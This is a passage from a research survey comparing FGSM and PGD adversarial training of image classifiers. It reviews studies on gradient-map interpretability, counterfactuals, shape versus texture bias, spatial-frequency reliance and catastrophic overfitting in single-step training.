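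But thresholds can't explain everything, because the uninformative patches in BlockMNIST also contain ink and the gradients of the PGD-trained networks didn't highlight them. Those networks were trained against ℓ2 perturbations, which can change a few pixels a lot. The choice of norm could therefore matter as much as the choice of PGD when people judge what a network has learned about digits.

### Counterfactual digits

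A counterfactual is an altered input that makes a network choose a particular other class. Like an adversarial example, it comes from following gradients, but the search isn't confined to a small budget and tries to show what the network expects the other class to look like. Appachi Senthilkumar (2024), in *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, used counterfactuals to compare one ordinary network with three PGD-trained ones. The search minimises

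$$\ell(x', y^{+}) + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{dist}(x', x) + \lambda_2\,E(x' \mid y^{+})$$

where x is the original input, x′ is the counterfactual and y⁺ is the target class. The first term is small when the network assigns x′ to the target class. The distance term keeps x′ close to the original, and the energy term E is low for inputs that the network itself treats as typical of the target class. For MNIST, λ₁ was 0.01 and λ₂ was 0.5, so the search gave priority to what the network had learned over staying close to the original image.

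The thesis measures how implausible each counterfactual is by its average distance from the 100 nearest real examples of the target class, so a lower score is better. For images, the distance is based on structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.

Appachi Senthilkumar scored two kinds of counterfactual. For the boundary score, the search for a counterfactual stopped when the target class reached a probability of 0.5. For the class score, it continued until the gradient was close to zero or it had taken 1,000 steps. Each score is an average over five runs with 100 inputs each. The networks had one hidden layer, and all the training attacks used a step size of 0.01.

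| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.2 | Boundary score | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.1% | 0.2% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.05, 7 steps | 98.3% | 6.2% | 0.416 | 0.262 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.1, 13 steps | 98.4% | 29.8% | 0.411 | 0.236 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3, 40 steps | 96.9% | 65.3% | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| Housing, ordinary | 85.7% | 21.7% | 1.673 | 2.358 |
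| Housing, ε = 0.05, 7 steps | 84.0% | 35.0% | 1.390 | 2.632 |
| Housing, ε = 0.1, 13 steps | 81.0% | 57.2% | 1.224 | 2.884 |
| Housing, ε = 0.3, 40 steps | 77.1% | 64.7% | 1.196 | 2.762 |

On MNIST, every PGD-trained network produced more plausible counterfactuals than the ordinary one. In the thesis's example, the most robust network turns a 3 into a far more convincing 8 than the ordinary network does. Appachi Senthilkumar concludes that more robust networks are also more explainable.

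The class scores improve with each stronger setting, but plausibility and robustness rise at very different rates. Training at ε = 0.05 accounted for about three quarters of the total improvement in the class score, although that network was only 6.2% accurate under PGD at ε = 0.2. Raising the training ε from 0.05 to 0.3 added 59 percentage points of robust accuracy but only a little plausibility. The boundary scores of the three PGD-trained networks hardly differ.

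"Stronger" here means both a larger budget and more steps, so the results can't show which of the two helped. The comparison included no FGSM-trained network. The score also doesn't quite measure readability, since a blurred average of many 8s might be close to real 8s without looking like a good 8.

Each entry in the housing data is a row of eight numbers, which the networks sorted into two classes. PGD training made the boundary counterfactuals more plausible there too, but it made the class counterfactuals less plausible than the ordinary network's. Appachi Senthilkumar suggests that robust training moved the network's representation of a typical entry away from the real data, citing the larger loss of clean accuracy. A small change to a table entry can make it describe something quite different, whereas a 3 still looks like a 3 after every pixel changes slightly. Distance from real entries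 may also be a poor measure of plausibility when the columns hold different kinds of quantities. Either way, the benefit on MNIST seems to depend partly on the kind of data.

### A network with readable gates

Counterfactuals study a network from the outside. In *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025) instead used a deep linearly gated network, whose inside is easier to study. A ReLU acts like a gate that lets positive numbers through and blocks the rest. In an ordinary network, each gate depends on the gates before it in a complicated way. In a deep linearly gated network, one half computes the gates using only linear operations, and the other half uses those gates to produce the answer.

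In the fully connected version, each gate therefore depends on a single weighted sum of the pixels and is open when

$$E\cdot x + p > 0$$

where E holds one weight per pixel and p is a constant. The points where the sum is exactly zero form a flat surface, called a hyperplane, in the space of all images. An attack flips the gate by pushing the image across this surface.

Rao and colleagues compared ordinary training with 40-step PGD training at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. After PGD training, many of the gates' hyperplanes were farther from the images, and attacks flipped fewer gates. Blocking the gates with the most distant hyperplanes substantially reduced the PGD-trained networks' accuracy, so those gates were important.

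The threshold filters are a simple case of the same mechanism. If a gate opens when a single pixel exceeds 0.5, its hyperplane is 0.5 away from both black and white, so a change of 0.3 can't flip it. For gates that combine many pixels, the Euclidean distances that Rao and colleagues plot are a less reliable guide to whether an attack can flip the gate, because an ℓ∞ attack can change the weighted sum by ε times the total absolute weight. If all 784 weights are equal, an attack with ε = 0.3 can cross a Euclidean distance of 8.4.

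On MNIST, the fully connected network had 66.4% clean accuracy after PGD training, compared with 97.7% after ordinary training. A convolutional version did much better, with 97.5% accuracy on clean images and 78.9% under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3. Rao and colleagues used this version to measure how much the open gates for different digits overlap. For 0s and 1s, attacks raised the overlap from 59.7% to 78.1% in the ordinary network but only from 66.2% to 70.2% in the PGD-trained one.

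They conclude that PGD training limits the increase in overlap during an attack. This holds for many pairs of digits but not all. Under attack, the overlap between 3s and 8s fell from 81.4% to 75.7% in the ordinary network but rose from 85.4% to 87.4% in the PGD-trained network. On clean images, the overlap between classes was higher after PGD training, so the more robust network didn't simply keep a separate set of gates for each digit.

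Rao and colleagues also made pictures of the gate patterns. For each class, they recorded which gates were open, and which were closed, in more than 90% of the images. They then changed a blank image over 50 steps to match the pattern. The PGD-trained network's pictures had sharper, more distinctive digit shapes than the ordinary network's. When the gate patterns came from attacked images, the PGD-trained network's pictures still resembled the right class, while the ordinary network's were noisy.

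These pictures are better evidence of readable features than the overlap scores are, but only Rao and colleagues judged them. An image that matches the usual gates of a whole class is also weak evidence of how the network distinguishes a badly written 5 from an 8. With PGD training on Fashion-MNIST, the pictures were more readable, but the convolutional network's clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 67.8%.

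### FGSM training on digits, letters and house numbers

None of these comparisons includes an FGSM-trained network. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained one on each of three datasets: MNIST, notMNIST (letters in many typefaces) and SVHN. They converted the SVHN house numbers to greyscale and normalised their contrast, so the results aren't evidence about colour. The budget was 0.3 on all three datasets, but contrast normalisation changes the scale of the pixel values, so 0.3 on SVHN isn't comparable with the usual 8/255.

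The training loss was the average of the losses on clean and FGSM images. Ross and Doshi-Velez calculated each perturbation from the label the network predicted, not the true label. A perturbation calculated from the true label can reveal that label, so a network may learn to classify the attacked images more accurately than the clean ones.

They compared FGSM training with gradient regularisation, which penalises large input gradients directly:

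$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\,\lVert \nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\rVert_2^2$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the loss is nearly linear within the budget, FGSM training should have a similar effect, because an FGSM step raises the loss in proportion to the total size of the gradient. But the FGSM-trained networks had gradients about as large as those of ordinary networks. The budget was probably too large for a single step to be a good approximation, so the networks could lower their loss on FGSM images without becoming less sensitive to each pixel.

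The gradient maps fit this explanation. Ross and Doshi-Velez found the FGSM-trained networks' maps only slightly more interpretable than the ordinary networks' maps, and much less interpretable than the gradient-regularised networks' maps. They compared the maps by eye and say the comparison supports no quantitative claim. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a clearer improvement from FGSM training on MNIST, but they looked at the learned weights instead of the gradients.

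Two methods can give similar accuracy under a one-step attack but very different gradient maps. On FGSM images made to fool other networks, FGSM training sometimes did slightly better than gradient regularisation for perturbation budgets up to 0.3, and gradient regularisation generally did better above that. On SVHN, combining the methods gave the highest accuracy against FGSM attacks aimed directly at the network.

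Ross and Doshi-Velez also ran a pilot study with 11 people. The participants saw attacked images from three kinds of network: ordinary, gradient-regularised and distilled. Distillation trains a network a second time, on the probabilities that it produced after its first training. **The participants saw no images from the FGSM-trained networks.**

Each person saw 30 images, one for each combination of the ten digits and the three networks. Each image came from an attack that had made the network predict a chosen wrong digit, the target. On MNIST, the attack changed a few pixels at a time, and on SVHN it took repeated signed gradient steps towards the target. The participants, who did not know the original digit, named the most plausible and second most plausible labels, or answered that none was plausible.

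| Network | Target most plausible: MNIST | Target most plausible: SVHN | Mistake reasonable: MNIST | Mistake reasonable: SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-regularised | 16.4% | 46.3% | 41.8% | 81.5% |
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 40.0% | 26.0% | 63.3% |
| Distilled | 0.0% | 1.7% | 23.5% | 25.4% |

The gradient-regularised networks scored best on both datasets, and several participants described the MNIST digits altered to fool them as fairly convincing. But a mistake also counted as "reasonable" if the participant found the image unrecognisable, so an attack could score well by ruining the digit. The differences between the ordinary and gradient-regularised networks on this measure had p-values of 0.07 for MNIST and 0.08 for SVHN, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. On MNIST, the attack kept changing pixels until the network gave the target answer, so a network that was harder to fool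 may have produced more convincing digits partly because the attack had to change more of the image.

Ross and Doshi-Velez suggest that adversarial training, unlike gradient regularisation, doesn't make networks more interpretable, though they add that confirming this would take a larger study that includes adversarially trained networks. Their own evidence on FGSM training consists of the gradient maps. They didn't test PGD training, so their evidence can't be extended to it.

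## Colour photographs: shape and texture after FGSM and PGD training

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, used colour photographs to compare the features of FGSM-trained and PGD-trained networks, which none of the experiments on gradient maps or digits had done. They asked whether adversarial training makes a network rely more on an object's shape and less on its texture, the fine pattern of a surface such as fur or bark.

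They started from a result that Geirhos and colleagues published the same year. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified images such as a cat with elephant skin by shape about 22% of the time. After training on photographs restyled with the textures of paintings, the same architecture classified by shape 81% of the time. Adversarial training leaves the textures of the training photographs almost intact, so it wasn't obvious that it would also make a network rely more on shape.

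### Eleven networks per dataset

Zhang and Zhu used CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and Caltech-256, a set of 30,607 photographs in 257 categories. They trained 11 ResNet-18 networks on each dataset. These included four trained against 20-step PGD with ℓ∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, three against 20-step PGD under the ℓ2 norm, and two against FGSM at 4/255 and 8/255. The FGSM-trained and PGD-trained networks with equal ℓ∞ budgets therefore differ mainly in the number of attack steps.

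The last two networks were trained only on clean images. One is ordinary, and the other is underfitted, with clean accuracy about as low as that of the adversarially trained networks. The underfitted network is a control that makes it possible to tell whether a difference came from adversarial training or from lower accuracy.

In the table, the first number in each cell is clean accuracy and the second is robust accuracy.

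| Training | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.52%, 0% | 83.32%, 0% | 72.02%, 0.01% |
| Underfitted | 86.79%, 0% | 69.04%, 0% | 60.05%, 0.01% |
| FGSM, 4/255 | 88.13%, 25.08% | 73.91%, 15.16% | 63.43%, 0.13% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 84.90%, 34.25% | 70.88%, 20.02% | 66.21%, 0.01% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 89.17%, 30.85% | 72.22%, 20.10% | 61.85%, 6.87% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 86.27%, 44.81% | 66.41%, 31.16% | 54.42%, 14.25% |

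Every robust accuracy was measured against 40-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Networks trained at 4/255 were therefore tested at twice their training budget, so a score near zero doesn't show that they lacked robustness to smaller perturbations.

On CIFAR-10, PGD training with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 gave robust accuracies of 7.53%, 39.11%, 30.85% and 44.81%. The 39.11% is probably a misprint, because robust accuracy rises steadily with the budget on the other two datasets.

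The networks for Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet started from weights already trained on ImageNet, so adversarial training may have changed their features less, or differently, than if they had started from random weights.

### Three kinds of altered photograph

Zhang and Zhu altered the test photographs in three ways and never trained the networks on them. Stylising repaints each photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which replaces most of the texture but keeps the overall layout. Patch-shuffling cuts each photograph into a grid of 2×2, 4×4 or 8×8 patches and rearranges them at random. This keeps most of the texture but breaks up the shape, so a network that relies on shape should do badly.

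Saturation pushes each pixel value v, between 0 and 1, towards one of the two extremes:

$$v' = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\operatorname{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p}$$

The level p sets the strength of the saturation, and p = 2 leaves the image unchanged. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 at level 8 and 0.998 at level 1024, while a value of 0.4 becomes 0.002 at level 1024. The highest level pushes almost every value close to 0 or 1, which flattens any texture that lies wholly above or below 0.5 and leaves strong contours in place. But saturation removes texture imperfectly, because it also makes a faint texture that varies between 0.4 and 0.6 stark.

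CIFAR-10 images are too small for useful stylising or shuffling, so Zhang and Zhu only saturated them.

They scored each network by "accuracy on correctly classified images". They took the test images that the network classified correctly before any alteration, and measured how many it still classified correctly afterwards. This doesn't penalise a network for images it couldn't classify in the first place. But it also means that each network is tested on a slightly different set of images, and a less accurate network may be tested on only the easier ones.

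On Caltech-256, the choice of metric changes which network does better. The ordinary network classified 83.32% of the clean images correctly and 16.83% of those again after stylising, so it was right both times on 14.0% of the whole test set. For the network PGD-trained at 8/255, the corresponding figures were 66.41%, 19.75% and 13.1%. It therefore did better on the chosen metric, the share of correctly classified images that it still classified correctly after stylising, but it was right both times on fewer images. On Tiny ImageNet, the PGD-trained network did better on both metrics, and was right both times on 10.2% of the test set, compared with 5.2% for the ordinary network.

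### FGSM and PGD at the same budget

All the scores below use the metric of Zhang and Zhu, with saturation at level 1024.

| Training | Saturated CIFAR-10 | Saturated Caltech-256 | Saturated Tiny ImageNet | Stylised Caltech-256 | Stylised Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.06% | 20.03% | 1.93% | 16.83% | 7.25% |
| Underfitted | 26.13% | 23.08% | 2.65% | 9.75% | 7.16% |
| FGSM, 4/255 | 56.82% | 38.78% | 20.14% | 21.99% | 20.22% |
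| FGSM, 8/255 | 61.32% | 43.42% | 5.82% | 21.23% | 15.07% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 58.47% | 45.45% | 22.65% | 21.10% | 20.51% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 64.64% | 51.91% | 33.96% | 19.75% | 18.81% |

Both kinds of adversarial training raised every score. The underfitted network scored about as low as the ordinary one, or lower, so lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the gains. FGSM training clearly changed what these networks rely on, more than one would expect from the gradient maps of Ross and Doshi-Velez.

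PGD training at 8/255 beat FGSM training on saturated images by 3 points on CIFAR-10, 8 on Caltech-256 and 28 on Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 lead is doubtful because the PGD-trained network's score rises from 58.98% at saturation level 64 to 64.64% at level 1024, while the scores of all ten other networks fall. If Zhang and Zhu swapped these two figures by mistake, FGSM training would be ahead at level 1024. At level 16, where the figures look normal, PGD training leads 69.08% to 67.12%.

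On Caltech-256, the lead seems to reflect how robust the networks became rather than which attack they trained on. FGSM training at 8/255 and PGD training at 4/255 produced almost the same robust accuracy (20.02% and 20.10%) and similar scores on saturated images (43.42% and 45.45%).

PGD training had no general advantage on the stylised images. On Caltech-256, FGSM training was slightly ahead at both budgets. On Tiny ImageNet, the two methods were level at 4/255, and PGD was ahead at 8/255.

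Patch-shuffling should produce the opposite ranking, because networks that rely on shape lose more accuracy. With Caltech-256 photographs cut into a 2×2 grid, the ordinary network kept 84.76% of its correct answers, the FGSM-trained network at 8/255 kept 64.48% and the PGD-trained network at 8/255 kept 58.13%. The underfitted network kept 75.59%, so part of the difference comes from lower accuracy alone. With a 4×4 grid, the ordinary network kept 51.50%, the underfitted one 33.41% and the PGD-trained one 20.14%, so the share due to underfitting grew to more than half of the gap between the ordinary and PGD-trained networks.

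### The network that lost its robustness

The network FGSM-trained at 8/255 on Tiny ImageNet had a robust accuracy of 0.01%, the same as the ordinary network. Its clean accuracy was higher than that of the network FGSM-trained at 4/255, although training with larger perturbations normally lowers clean accuracy more. Both results suggest catastrophic overfitting. Zhang and Zhu don't discuss this possibility or report the accuracy against FGSM that would confirm it.

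But this network still differed from an ordinary one. It kept 15.07% of its correct answers on stylised images, about twice the ordinary network's 7.25%. At saturation level 8 it kept 41.83%, compared with 25.38% for the ordinary network and 49.8% for the network PGD-trained at 8/255. Most of this advantage disappeared under stronger saturation, and at level 1024 its score was only 5.82%. On 2×2 shuffled images it scored 57.42%, close to the underfitted network's 59.22%, so that test is little evidence of extra reliance on shape.

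So a network can tolerate moderate changes in texture and still have no measurable robustness at 8/255. It may have learned these features before the collapse and partly kept them afterwards. It may also have remained robust at smaller budgets. The network PGD-trained at 1/255 scored only 0.18% under the same 8/255 attack, but 18.31% on stylised images. A test at 1/255 or 2/255 would have helped distinguish these explanations.

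The networks trained with FGSM and PGD at 4/255 also show that networks can rely on texture to a similar degree yet differ greatly in robustness. Their scores on stylised and saturated images differ by less than 3 points, but robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was 0.13% after FGSM training and 6.87% after PGD training.

### Larger budgets

This table shows how robustness and the results of the three tests change together across the four PGD budgets on Caltech-256. Robust accuracy is again measured at 8/255. A lower score on shuffled images suggests more reliance on shape.

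| Training | Robust accuracy | Stylised | Saturated, level 1024 | Shuffled, 2×2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 16.83% | 20.03% | 84.76% |
| PGD, 1/255 | 1.70% | 22.07% | 34.80% | 78.11% |
| PGD, 2/255 | 7.51% | 21.89% | 37.83% | 74.25% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 20.10% | 21.10% | 45.45% | 68.54% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 31.16% | 19.75% | 51.91% | 58.13% |

On saturated and shuffled images, reliance on shape appears to grow with the budget. But on stylised images, the smallest budget gives the best score, and each increase lowers it a little. The ℓ2-trained networks follow the same pattern on stylised Caltech-256, where their score falls from 22.53% at the smallest budget to 20.14% at the largest.

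The decline from 22.07% to 19.75% is small and could partly reflect chance differences between training runs, since Zhang and Zhu trained only one network per setting. The stronger evidence is that robust accuracy rose by 29 points without any improvement on stylised images. As with the MNIST counterfactuals, a small training budget produced most of the benefit.

The tests probably disagree because none of them isolates shape. Applying a painting's style to a photograph can distort outlines and change colours as well as replace texture, and a network that stopped using fine detail during robust training may have few other cues left. Saturation leaves clear, high-contrast contours, which suit such a network much better.

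Lowering the contrast removes the PGD-trained network's advantage. When Zhang and Zhu reduced the saturation level to 0.5, which pushes pixel values towards mid-grey, the ordinary network kept 57.45% of its correct answers on Caltech-256 and the network PGD-trained at 8/255 kept 53.47%. Strong outlines survive this change, though fainter, so the robust network had not acquired a general ability to recognise objects by outline.

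### Gradient maps and a warping attack

Zhang and Zhu also compared gradient maps using SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from 100 copies of an image, each with random noise added. The adversarially trained networks' maps were sparser than the ordinary network's and followed the contours of objects, even in stylised and saturated photographs. Without SmoothGrad, the gradients of the ordinary and underfitted networks were especially noisy. This suggests that FGSM training also made the maps clearer, but Zhang and Zhu judged them by eye and gave no score comparing FGSM with PGD.

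A different kind of adversarial training didn't produce such maps. Zhang and Zhu trained a network on spatially transformed examples, which are images warped slightly to fool a classifier rather than altered pixel by pixel. This network was about as vulnerable to PGD as an ordinary network, and its saliency maps looked quite different from the PGD-trained network's. The average distance between its maps was close to the ordinary network's and far above the PGD-trained network's.

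Zhang and Zhu's slides for a talk on the same experiments, *Interpreting Adversarial Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, offer an explanation that could apply here. PGD often changes local features, so training on its examples works like data augmentation and teaches the network to ignore local damage. A slight warp moves the outlines but leaves most local texture intact, so training against warps would do little to reduce a network's use of texture. This is still a conjecture, but it fits the result and implies that claims about clear maps should name the attack used in training.

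### Shape bias on ImageNet

In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested three architectures on the mixed images that Geirhos's group made. The robust networks were trained on ImageNet against seven-step PGD, with perturbations limited to an ℓ2 norm of 3. On the usual score, they classified by shape 67% of the time on average, compared with 25% for ordinary networks.

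Chen and colleagues also avoided a weakness in Zhang and Zhu's metric. For each architecture, they altered only photographs that both the ordinary and the robust network had classified correctly. The table shows accuracy on the altered versions. The scrambled scores are averages over grids of 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8 patches.

| Network | Scrambled | Stylised | Black and white | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
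| AlexNet, ordinary | 34.59% | 6.31% | 20.08% | 7.72% |
| AlexNet, PGD | 16.92% | 9.11% | 35.25% | 9.30% |
| GoogLeNet, ordinary | 49.74% | 13.74% | 43.48% | 10.17% |
| GoogLeNet, PGD | 31.15% | 12.54% | 44.55% | 24.12% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 58.04% | 10.68% | 16.96% | 3.95% |
| ResNet-50, PGD | 34.46% | 15.62% | 53.89% | 22.30% |

Chen and colleagues write that the robust networks did better on all three kinds of texture-free image, but the robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse on stylised images. The stylised images again give the weakest evidence, while the other tests support a shift towards shape. The gains on black-and-white images were similar to those on saturated images. The robust ResNet-50 still recognised fewer than a quarter of the silhouettes.

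### Shape or spatial frequency

Spatial frequency offers another way to describe these results. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail, including much of an object's texture. A PGD-trained network might only have learned to ignore high frequencies, which would make its shape bias a side effect.

Zhang and Zhu filtered the Caltech-256 test images to keep only low or only high frequencies. With low frequencies alone, a PGD-trained network kept 71.1% of its correct answers, and the ordinary network kept 15.8%. With high frequencies alone, the PGD-trained network kept 3.6% and the ordinary network 16.5%. Zhang and Zhu don't state the perturbation budget used in training. They interpret the result as evidence of shape bias because contours are closer to low-frequency information than textures are, but a blurred photograph also preserves colours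 and rough layout.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, measured shape bias and performance on low frequencies in 48 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways, including PGD training under both norms but not FGSM training. Networks that did better on low frequencies also tended to have more shape bias, with a rank correlation of 0.66. One clear exception was a network trained on stylised images. It had a shape bias of 0.81, on a scale where 1 means always classifying by shape, but did worse on low frequencies than the ordinary network, whose shape bias was 0.21. So a network can develop a strong shape bias without relying more on low frequencies.

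Shape bias does not explain robustness. Among the PGD-trained networks, Gavrikov and Keuper found the highest robust accuracy at a shape bias of about 0.5, compared with a human average of 0.96, and lower accuracy on either side of that peak. Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias and robust accuracy were not significantly correlated. The PGD-trained networks shared all their training settings except the attack, so the relationship might differ under other settings.

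*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) compares networks using the small image distortions to which their sensitivities differ most. These distortions reliably separated AlexNet from ResNet-50 when both had trained on stylised images, but adversarially trained networks behaved quite differently. This suggests that two training methods can both shift networks from a texture bias towards a shape bias, yet leave them sensitive to different changes in an image.

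A more direct test is to force a network to use certain frequencies and see whether it becomes robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, after studying networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex. The more robust of these networks relied more on very low frequencies (below 3.5 cycles per image) and on a middle band (28 to 56 cycles per image). Reliance on the middle band had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the gain in robustness.

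Shao and colleagues then trained new networks on photographs, 30% or 50% of which were scrambled outside a chosen frequency band. The networks came to rely more on that band, as intended. But favouring the middle band made them less robust, despite the near-perfect correlation. Favouring low frequencies made them only modestly more robust, even though the shift in reliance was much larger than in the brain-guided networks. Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequencies is probably a consequence of learning more human-like representations, not the main cause of robustness.

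They didn't use adversarial training, so their result doesn't establish what happens in PGD-trained networks. It is still a good reason to distrust explanations based on a correlation between robustness and either frequency or shape.

It is also unsettled whether PGD training makes networks more like people in the band of spatial frequencies they use to recognise objects, because the result depends on how one treats low contrast. According to Gavrikov and Keuper, *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) found that people use a band one octave wide, that ordinary networks use a wider one, and that adversarial training widens it further. When Gavrikov and Keuper repeated the measurement with a correction for robust networks' poor accuracy on low-contrast images, the adversarially trained networks had some of the narrowest bands.

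### Shape and readability

The claim that ordinary networks prefer texture is disputed. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that images combining the shape of one class with the texture of another usually spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and that the added texture often includes pieces of outline and colour. A network may then choose the texture class because the image contains more evidence for it.

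Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from images and measured how much accuracy 20 people and 12 networks retained. None of the networks had been adversarially trained. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed away much of the texture. It kept 83% when the researchers shuffled a 3×3 grid of patches, but only 28% with a 6×6 grid. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of small parts.

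On this view, PGD training may shift a network's reliance from local shapes to larger ones, rather than from texture to shape. That would explain why the robust networks' accuracy fell so much when Zhang and Zhu cut photographs into four patches, which breaks up large shapes but leaves many small parts whole.

PGD training also seems to make networks less like people in one way, since it made them worse at recognising objects from rearranged parts on Caltech-256, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. People can evidently do this. Participants in the study by Burgert and colleagues kept 97% of their accuracy with a 3×3 grid and 76% with a 6×6 grid. They were choosing among 16 broad categories, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the Caltech-256 scores.

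Chen and colleagues also found that many hidden units in their robust networks had changed from detecting objects to detecting simpler things, such as colours and textures. The units as a group favoured neither shape nor texture, although the networks' answers strongly favoured shape. The preference for shape must therefore come largely from how the network combines its units, and counting shape answers can't show whether a person could understand how it does so.

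## When single-step training collapses, and what happens to the features

Zhang and Zhu trained a network with FGSM at 8/255 on Tiny ImageNet, and it had no measurable robustness to PGD, probably because of catastrophic overfitting. Such collapses complicate comparisons of FGSM and PGD training, because a collapsed network's features may differ a lot from those of a single-step network that stayed robust. Single-step training doesn't always collapse. Goodwin and colleagues trained robust networks with single ℓ2 steps.

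### How a collapse happens

Early in training, the loss is almost linear within the perturbation budget, so FGSM finds a perturbation close to the worst one. Training on the perturbed images lowers the loss at the end of the FGSM step and, because the loss is nearly linear, at smaller perturbations too. The network becomes somewhat robust to PGD.

FGSM training updates the weights using only the loss at the end of the step. Suppose the loss for one image is 0.5 on the original, 6 halfway along the step and 0.4 at the end. FGSM training computes only the 0.4, so no update lowers the loss at the halfway point. PGD with steps a quarter as long would reach that point in two steps.

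Once the loss surface starts to curve like this, FGSM images become easier to classify and the training loss falls, which tends to increase the curvature further. Training no longer penalises errors on the damaging perturbations, so the network can return to using features that work only on clean images. Its robustness to PGD can disappear within one epoch (a single pass through the training images).

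Mądry and colleagues measured the result on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The table shows the accuracy of their smaller network after three kinds of training.

| Training | Clean images | FGSM | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |

A network ten times wider showed the same pattern after FGSM training, with accuracy of 90.3% on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. Both networks classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to label leaking, which Ross and Doshi-Velez avoided by calculating perturbations from predicted labels instead of true ones.

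Transfer tests by Mądry and colleagues support this explanation. They made FGSM images with one FGSM-trained network and tested them on a second, trained the same way from different starting weights. The second network classified 90.7% of them correctly, again more than the 87.4% for clean images. The perturbations therefore seem to carry information about the label that both networks had learned to use.

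### Random starts, step sizes and early stopping

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named catastrophic overfitting and showed that small changes to FGSM training could avoid it. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, tested it using 50-step PGD with ten restarts, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Start of the FGSM step | Step size | Early stopping | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
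|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | No | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Original image | 8/255 | Yes | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | No | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | No | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | No | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | No | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Random | 16/255 | Yes | 70.93% | 40.38% |

Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69% robust accuracy in 69 minutes. Single-step training with a random start and a suitable step size achieved most of that robustness in about 12 minutes.

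Early stopping ends training when accuracy under a short PGD attack suddenly drops. It preserved much of the robustness but lowered clean accuracy by about 14 points. The stopped runs took about two thirds of the usual time, so they probably ended while the learning rate was still high and the weights hadn't settled.

On MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.3, Wong and colleagues got 88.77% robust accuracy from FGSM training with a random start and 89.90% from PGD training. But an older FGSM method with a more restricted random start averaged 34.58% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Whether a network collapses can depend on the random seed, so one FGSM-trained network is weak evidence about the method.

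They suggested that random starts help by making the training examples more varied. Plain FGSM changes pixels only by the full ε, so the network never trains on intermediate changes. In support, they found that PGD perturbations against a collapsed network contained more changes of intermediate size than those against a robust network. The example with the high loss halfway along the step would produce this pattern.

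Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested whether a lack of variety in the training examples explains the collapse. They altered ten-step PGD so that, as in FGSM, it changed every pixel by +ε or −ε. Training on these less varied examples gave 50.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD and zero for FGSM, which collapsed. Lack of variety therefore can't be enough to cause a collapse.

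Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. For step size α and an image with d pixel values, the root-mean-square length of the perturbation is

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

With a budget of ε = 8/255 and a step size of α = 10/255, the formula gives a perturbation length of about 7.1/255 times √d, compared with 8/255 times √d for plain FGSM. The error of the linear approximation grows with the square of the length, so even this modest reduction helps. With α = 16/255, the length is the full 8/255 times √d, because a step that large reaches the edge of the budget from any starting point. Wong and colleagues saw training collapse at that step size.

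Andriushchenko and Flammarion then ran FGSM without a random start, using a step of 7/255. With early stopping, it reached 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. But perturbation length does not fully explain collapse. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) points out that a later method, N-FGSM, prevents collapse even with longer perturbations.

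### Measuring how fast the gradient changes

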